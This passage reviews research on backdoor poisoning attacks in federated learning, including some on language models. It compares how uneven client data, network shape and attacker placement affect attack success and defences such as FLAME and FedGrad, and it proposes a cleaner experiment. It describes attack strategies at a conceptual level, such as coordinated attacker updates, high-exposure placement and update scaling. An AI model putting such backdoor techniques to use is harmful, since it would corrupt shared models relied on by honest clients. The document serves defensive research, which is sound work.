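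The defence also reduced attack success to about 0 within 100 rounds on moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) with 5% attackers, although accuracy rose more slowly. On CIFAR-10, clipping could start only after about 50 rounds, when the clients' models had become similar enough to average usefully. It then contained the attack, but tighter limits reduced accuracy more. Syros and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

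Bouchiha and colleagues' results give some support to the principle. When clients gave more weight to their neighbours' models and less to their own, backdoors lasted longer under the weaker defences. But clipping alone did badly against newer attacks, and a method that clips neighbours' models relative to the client's own was the weakest of the thirteen defences they tested. They did not test the rule with two limits.

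The network also affects which defences work. In the phone-sensor task, clients on a ring recovered from the backdoor in 24 rounds with ordinary clipping, but those on random, small-world and scale-free networks had not recovered after 50. Only two of the thirteen defences removed the backdoor on all six networks. Against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, no defence kept attack success in the worst-affected client below 67%.

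A defence can also look strong because the attackers in its tests sit in poor positions. BALANCE, a 2024 method, has each client reject any neighbour's model that differs too much from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei rebuilt two of the networks from its original evaluation, with four attackers among 20 clients. With the attackers in their original places, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on the random network and 16.0% on the ring. Moving the same four attackers to high-exposure positions raised the success rate to 99.8% on the random network and 82.4% on the ring.

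## Whether uneven client data weakens or strengthens a backdoor

Published results differ on whether uneven client data strengthens or weakens a backdoor. The illustration of push and push-back assumed that every honest client weakens the backdoor by the same amount. This is unlikely with uneven data, because a client that has no pictures of a class can do little to correct the model's mistakes on it. Uneven data can also limit the attackers, who have to train their trigger on whatever examples they have.

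### Two effects that can cancel

Zawad and colleagues saw attack success fall when client data was uneven, and they think this is because the few classes each client holds weaken the trigger's effect. *FedLSG* adds that poisoned updates influence honest clients more easily when clients have similar data, so diverse data gives some protection.

In contrast, Syros and colleagues found that backdoor attacks succeeded more often when client data were uneven, which they attribute to a shortage of honest clients able to correct the backdoor. Uneven data also make honest updates point in more varied directions, so they partly cancel each other and attackers are harder to detect among them.

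In the illustration, the backdoor breaks even at an attacker share of 17%. That share would fall to 9% if uneven data halved only the honest clients' push, rise to 29% if it halved only the attackers' push, and stay at 17% if it halved both.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports that as data became more uneven, honest clients' updates spread apart in direction, just as ordinary attackers' updates did. On tweets divided among 5,600 clients, the success of two ordinary attacks changed little between Dirichlet parameters of 0.01 and 100, whether 0.1% or 1% of clients were malicious.

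The paper then tests an attack called CollaPois, in which all attackers steer toward the same backdoored model. Their updates agree whatever data they hold, so uneven data scatters only the honest updates. In the worst case, every honest update leans against the attackers', at an angle $\beta$ from direct opposition. If all updates have the same length, attackers with a share $s$ of the clients win the round when

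$$s \ge (1-s)\cos\beta$$

At an angle of 60°, attackers need to control a third of the clients, and at 85° they need only 8%. The published theorem replaces the cosine with an approximation that reaches zero at about 81°. Above that angle, it implies that no attackers are needed, so the theorem is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Uneven client data had a small measured effect on attack success. With 1% attackers, average success was 79.89% at a Dirichlet parameter of 100, 80.00% at 1 and 83.33% at 0.01, where a lower parameter means more uneven data. Under one of the three training methods, success fell slightly as the data became more uneven.

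### What "non-IID" combines

A switch from IID to non-IID data can change at least four things:

- **How much honest clients differ from one another.** This affects how many of them can correct the backdoor and how far their updates agree.
- **How far the attackers' data lies from the overall mix.** Most experimenters split the data once for everyone, so this changes together with the honest clients' data. An exception is Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, who by default drew the attackers' clean data from the overall mix and so made only the honest clients' data uneven.
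- **How much data each client has.** In *FL-PBM* (2026), every IID client had 1,500 traffic-sign images, 150 in each of ten classes. Non-IID clients had three to six classes with 100 to 200 images in each, or 300 to 1,200 in total. A comparison between the two therefore changes the amount of data as well as the mix.
- **Which edges a client keeps, if clients share out one graph.** A split by communities changes this as well as the mix of classes.

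### Plain averaging

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that uneven data helped the attackers. The attack planted ten backdoors at once in a CIFAR-10 model, one for each class, with 30% of the 100 clients malicious. Average success was 88.83% with IID data and 93.69% with uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). Nine of the ten backdoors became stronger. The one for cars gained 13 percentage points, while the one for aircraft lost 2.

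Hao and colleagues suggest that uneven data makes training less stable and the model more vulnerable. Clean accuracy fell from 89.87% to 86.70% with uneven data, but a less accurate model is not always easier to attack. When they divided IID data among 1,000 clients instead of 100, clean accuracy fell to 70.19% and attack success also fell, to 71.97%.

Hao and colleagues' triggers also work without a backdoor. Each trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that the attackers fit to the shared model. On a model trained on clean IID data, the triggers still succeeded 77.39% of the time, and poisoning added only 11.44 points. Hao and colleagues report no result for a clean model trained on uneven data, so the extra 4.86 points with uneven data may come from triggers that fool the model more easily rather than from a stronger backdoor.

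*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared IID and non-IID (uneven) data with 10% attackers, testing three attacks on each of three dataset and network combinations. Under plain averaging, attack success was lower on uneven data in five of the nine cases, unchanged at 100% in three and 0.3 points higher in one. The largest fall was from 83.86% to 60.16%, for a simple patch trigger on one CIFAR-10 network. On the network that Hao and colleagues used, the same attack's success fell by only about 1 point.

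For language models, *FedGraph* (2026) tested five attacks that make a chatbot respond negatively when a trigger is present. Four of the ten clients were malicious. The paper's text describes uneven data as amplifying the attacks, but its results under plain averaging mostly show the opposite:

| Dirichlet parameter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, five attacks | 55.85% | 61.82% | 67.72% | 72.92% | 66.15% |
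| MTBA alone | 6.32% | 29.29% | 57.58% | 56.12% | 50.00% |

Most of the difference between a parameter of 0.1 and IID data comes from MTBA, an attack with several triggers. The other four attacks averaged 68% success at 0.1 and 70% with IID data, so uneven data hardly affected them.

*FedLSG* compared a community split of graph data with a random one. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more often under the random split on PubMed (99.78% against 95.23%) and on Flickr, a network of images (90.04% against 83.26%), but the split made almost no difference on the Citeseer citation network. This agrees with the node-classification results in Liu, Lai and colleagues' benchmark. Neither study shows whether classes or edges are responsible for the difference.

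### Defences on uneven data

*FedLSG*'s own defence reversed the order on PubMed. Attack success was 42.30% with the community split and 8.79% with the random split. On Citeseer and Flickr, the defence reduced attack success to zero with both splits.

Yan and colleagues' results also change when a defence is running. They tested six existing defences in each of their nine cases, giving 54 comparisons. Attack success was higher on uneven data in 29, lower in 17 and the same in 8. They say most of these defences get significantly worse when data are uneven, but only three of the six did against the patch trigger on their main network.

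Attack success was more than 50 percentage points higher with uneven data than with IID data in eight comparisons, all involving FLAME or Multi-Krum, which discard updates that lie far from the rest. For the patch trigger under FLAME, success was 3.47% with IID data and 93.39% with uneven data. Success was more than 50 points lower with uneven data in four comparisons, all involving an attack that poisons only a few layers of the network.

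Defences of this kind can increase the attackers' share of the updates by rejecting honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones. In *FedGraph*'s tests with mildly uneven data, FLAME rejected about half of the honest updates but only 19% of the malicious ones, averaged over the five attacks. The attackers made up 40% of the clients, so they would supply about 52% of the updates that remained after filtering.

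Newer defences can keep attack success low on uneven data, but they often flag honest clients as attackers. The defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) held success to about 2% at Dirichlet parameters from 0.3 to 0.7, but wrongly flagged honest clients 24% to 29% of the time. The errors fell mostly on a few clients whose ordinary data resembled an attack, and the five worst affected were flagged 82% to 93% of the time. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate under 10% for its own defence and 31% to 32% for the closest rival that stopped attacks about as well. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* advises servers to filter clients more cautiously when data are uneven.

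Uneven data can also help defences that, like FoolsGold, look for clients whose updates are unusually similar. FedGrad and FedGraph both look for this similarity, but FedGraph detected fewer malicious updates when the data was most uneven. It caught 98% of them at Dirichlet parameters of 10 and 100, but 85% at 0.1, and only 56% for one attack.

### Mild and severe splits

Nguyen and colleagues found that with FedGrad running, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 5% however uneven the honest clients' data were. They tested different defences from Yan and colleagues, which may explain why the two papers' results seem to conflict. Yan and colleagues' own defence also kept attack success about equally low on even and uneven data. Once a defence removes nearly every attacker, uneven data can have little effect on attack success.

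The two papers also made their data uneven differently. Nguyen and colleagues sorted clients into ten groups, one for each class, and sent a fixed fraction of each class's examples to its group. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of split but sends each example to the group for its class with probability $q$, so a higher $q$ makes the data more uneven.

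Yan and colleagues use a parameter $h$, with 0.9 as their non-IID setting and 1.0 as IID. They call it a concentration parameter, which suggests a Dirichlet split, but they cite an earlier paper for the method and neither kind of split becomes IID at 1.0. The chi-squared distance that Zawad and colleagues used helps to show how much this matters. For $K$ equally common classes and a Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ for each class, a client's average distance from the overall mix is

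$$\frac{K-1}{K\alpha+1}$$

With ten classes, this gives the following distances:

| Split | Distance from the overall mix |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet, 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dirichlet, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Class groups, $q$ = 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Class groups, $q$ = 0.9 | 7.1 |

A value of 0.9 could therefore mean mildly or extremely uneven data. Yan and colleagues' main model lost less than 2 points of clean accuracy on the uneven data under plain averaging, which suggests the unevenness was mild. If so, FLAME failed on data less uneven than FedGrad's default setting of 0.5, and the choice of defence mattered more than the degree of unevenness.

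In one extra test, on handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues also gave the attackers uneven data. The attack success rate was again about 5%, but the defence was running, so the result is little evidence of how the attackers' data affects the backdoor itself.

### Success client by client

Averaging attack success over clients can hide a backdoor that works reliably on a few of them. Suppose it works on 90% of triggered inputs for three of 20 honest clients and on 10% for the other 17. The average is 22%, the same as if it worked on 22% of triggered inputs for every client.

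For this reason, *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* reports results for separate groups of clients. With 0.5% of clients malicious and robust aggregation in place, CollaPois succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients. For the FEMNIST handwriting dataset, the paper ranks honest clients by the sum of their clean accuracy and attack success, and compares each group's class mix with the attackers':

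| Honest clients | Attack success | Similarity to the attackers' class mix |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.49% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.11% | 0.91 |
| Next 25% | 58.21% | 0.90 |
| Bottom half | 31.60% | 0.85 |

The average over all these clients is about 47%. Ranking clients by their results guarantees some spread, but this spread is too large to be explained by chance. A FEMNIST client has about 36 test images on average, so its success rate would typically vary by around 8 points at random. The similarity scores differ only slightly between groups, but they suggest that the backdoor works best on honest clients whose data resemble the attackers'.

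Measuring attack success separately for each client can overstate it, because the paper's formula counts every triggered input, including those that already belong to the target class. The tweets have only two classes, and at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 most clients hold tweets almost entirely from one class. If a client holds only target-class tweets, a clean model with 75% accuracy would assign about 75% of them to the target class, so the client would pass the 70% mark without a backdoor. The problem should be much smaller on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, but the figure of 15% of clients needs a recount without target-class inputs.

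### Personalised models

When client data are very uneven, one shared model may suit nobody well, so personalised federated learning gives each client its own version. *DCInject* (2026) describes an attack that survives several kinds of personalisation. This result challenges researchers' earlier expectation that adapting the model to clean local data might remove the backdoor and so protect honest clients.

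Attack success depends heavily on which part of the model the clients still share. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a personalisation method in which clients average the encoder, the part that turns raw data into features, but keep their own final layers. One of four clients was malicious. Under plain averaging, attack success averaged 95% and varied little between runs. Personalisation lowered the average but did not make any single run safe. Average success on the three honest clients ranged from 14% to 100% over five runs that differed only in their random starting point. The backdoor sits in the encoder, which clients share under both methods.

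CollaPois became less successful as data became more uneven under only one training method, MetaFed, and the drop was slight. MetaFed builds personalised models by passing knowledge between similar clients. According to the paper, very uneven data leaves a client with few similar neighbours from which to pick up the backdoor.

In prototype-based federated learning, clients share only a typical representation of each class instead of a whole model. *BAPFL* (2025) found that two ordinary attacks did poorly in this setting, while an attack designed for it succeeded at least 75% of the time at every level of data unevenness tested.

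### Sorting the conflicting results

The table sorts the main results by what the experimenters changed and how they measured success. The last column shows how more uneven data affected attack success.

| Result | Whose data became uneven | Defence | Success measured on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues | All clients | No | Shared model | Lower |
| Syros and colleagues | All clients | No | Clients' own models | Higher |
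| Hao and colleagues | All clients | No | Shared model | 4.9 points higher |
| Yan and colleagues, plain averaging | All clients | No | Shared model | Mostly the same or lower |
| *FedGraph*, plain averaging | All clients | No | Shared model | Lower, mainly for one attack |
| CollaPois | All clients, but attackers' updates agree anyway | No | Average over clients | 3.4 points higher |
| *FedLSG*, plain averaging | All clients, by graph community | No | One overall rate | Slightly lower |
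| *FedLSG*, own defence | All clients, by graph community | Yes | One overall rate | Higher on PubMed |
| Yan and colleagues, six defences | All clients | Yes | Shared model | Higher in 29 of 54 cases |
| Nguyen and colleagues, FedGrad | Honest clients only | Yes | Shared model | None |
| Liu, Lai and colleagues | All clients, by class, amount or community | No | Separate client groups | Depends on task and network |

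Separating results with a defence from those without one resolves much of the disagreement. Uneven client data increases attack success most under defences that misclassify unusual honest clients as attackers. Under plain averaging, which has no defence, most of the changes in attack success are small, and more of them are decreases than increases.

The attackers' data explains some of the remaining differences between results. When client data is uneven, ordinary attackers' updates scatter along with the honest ones. The first effect weakens the backdoor and the second strengthens it, so they may roughly cancel. CollaPois keeps the attackers' updates from scattering and gains a little from uneven data. Mei and colleagues used artificial images to give attackers the classes they lacked, which prevented most of the usual decline in attack success.

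Two pairs of studies still disagree. Hao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on uneven data, while Yan and colleagues found that they succeeded slightly less often, although both used the same dataset, type of network and number of clients. The two studies differed in attacker share, trigger and data split, any of which could explain the disagreement. Syros and colleagues also found a clear rise in attack success on uneven data, while Zawad and colleagues found a fall. The attackers in the Syros study multiplied their updates by ten and sent them directly to their neighbours, whereas those in the Zawad study did not multiply their updates and sent them through a server.

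### Varying the three factors separately

Nobody has varied attacker share, the attackers' data and the honest clients' data independently in one experiment. A modest experiment could use attacker shares of 1%, 5% and 20%. The attackers' data could follow the overall mix, be as uneven as a typical honest client's, or contain a single class. The honest clients' data could be IID or follow a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5 or 0.1. Running each of the 27 combinations ten times under plain averaging and ten times with a defence such as FLAME would take 540 runs, far fewer than Liu, Lai and colleagues' benchmark needed.

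An experiment to isolate the effect of uneven client data would need to give every client the same amount of data and keep the honest clients' combined class mix constant. All attackers would use the same complete trigger, which must not make a clean model predict the target class, and each would poison the same number of examples. The experimenters would measure attack success on the shared model and for each client, excluding inputs that already belong to the target class.

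If backdoor success rose when only the honest clients' data became more uneven, the likely cause would be that their updates counteract the backdoor less. If success fell when only the attackers' data became more uneven, the cause would be that they train the trigger less well. Both effects could occur, and the net result might then depend on the attacker share. The weaker counteraction from honest clients should matter most near the share at which their updates just offset the attackers' updates.

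Experiments that divide a graph among clients also need to control for the number of edges. Experimenters could randomly remove edges from a community split until its clients have as few edges as under a random split. Any remaining difference in attack success could not come from the number of edges.
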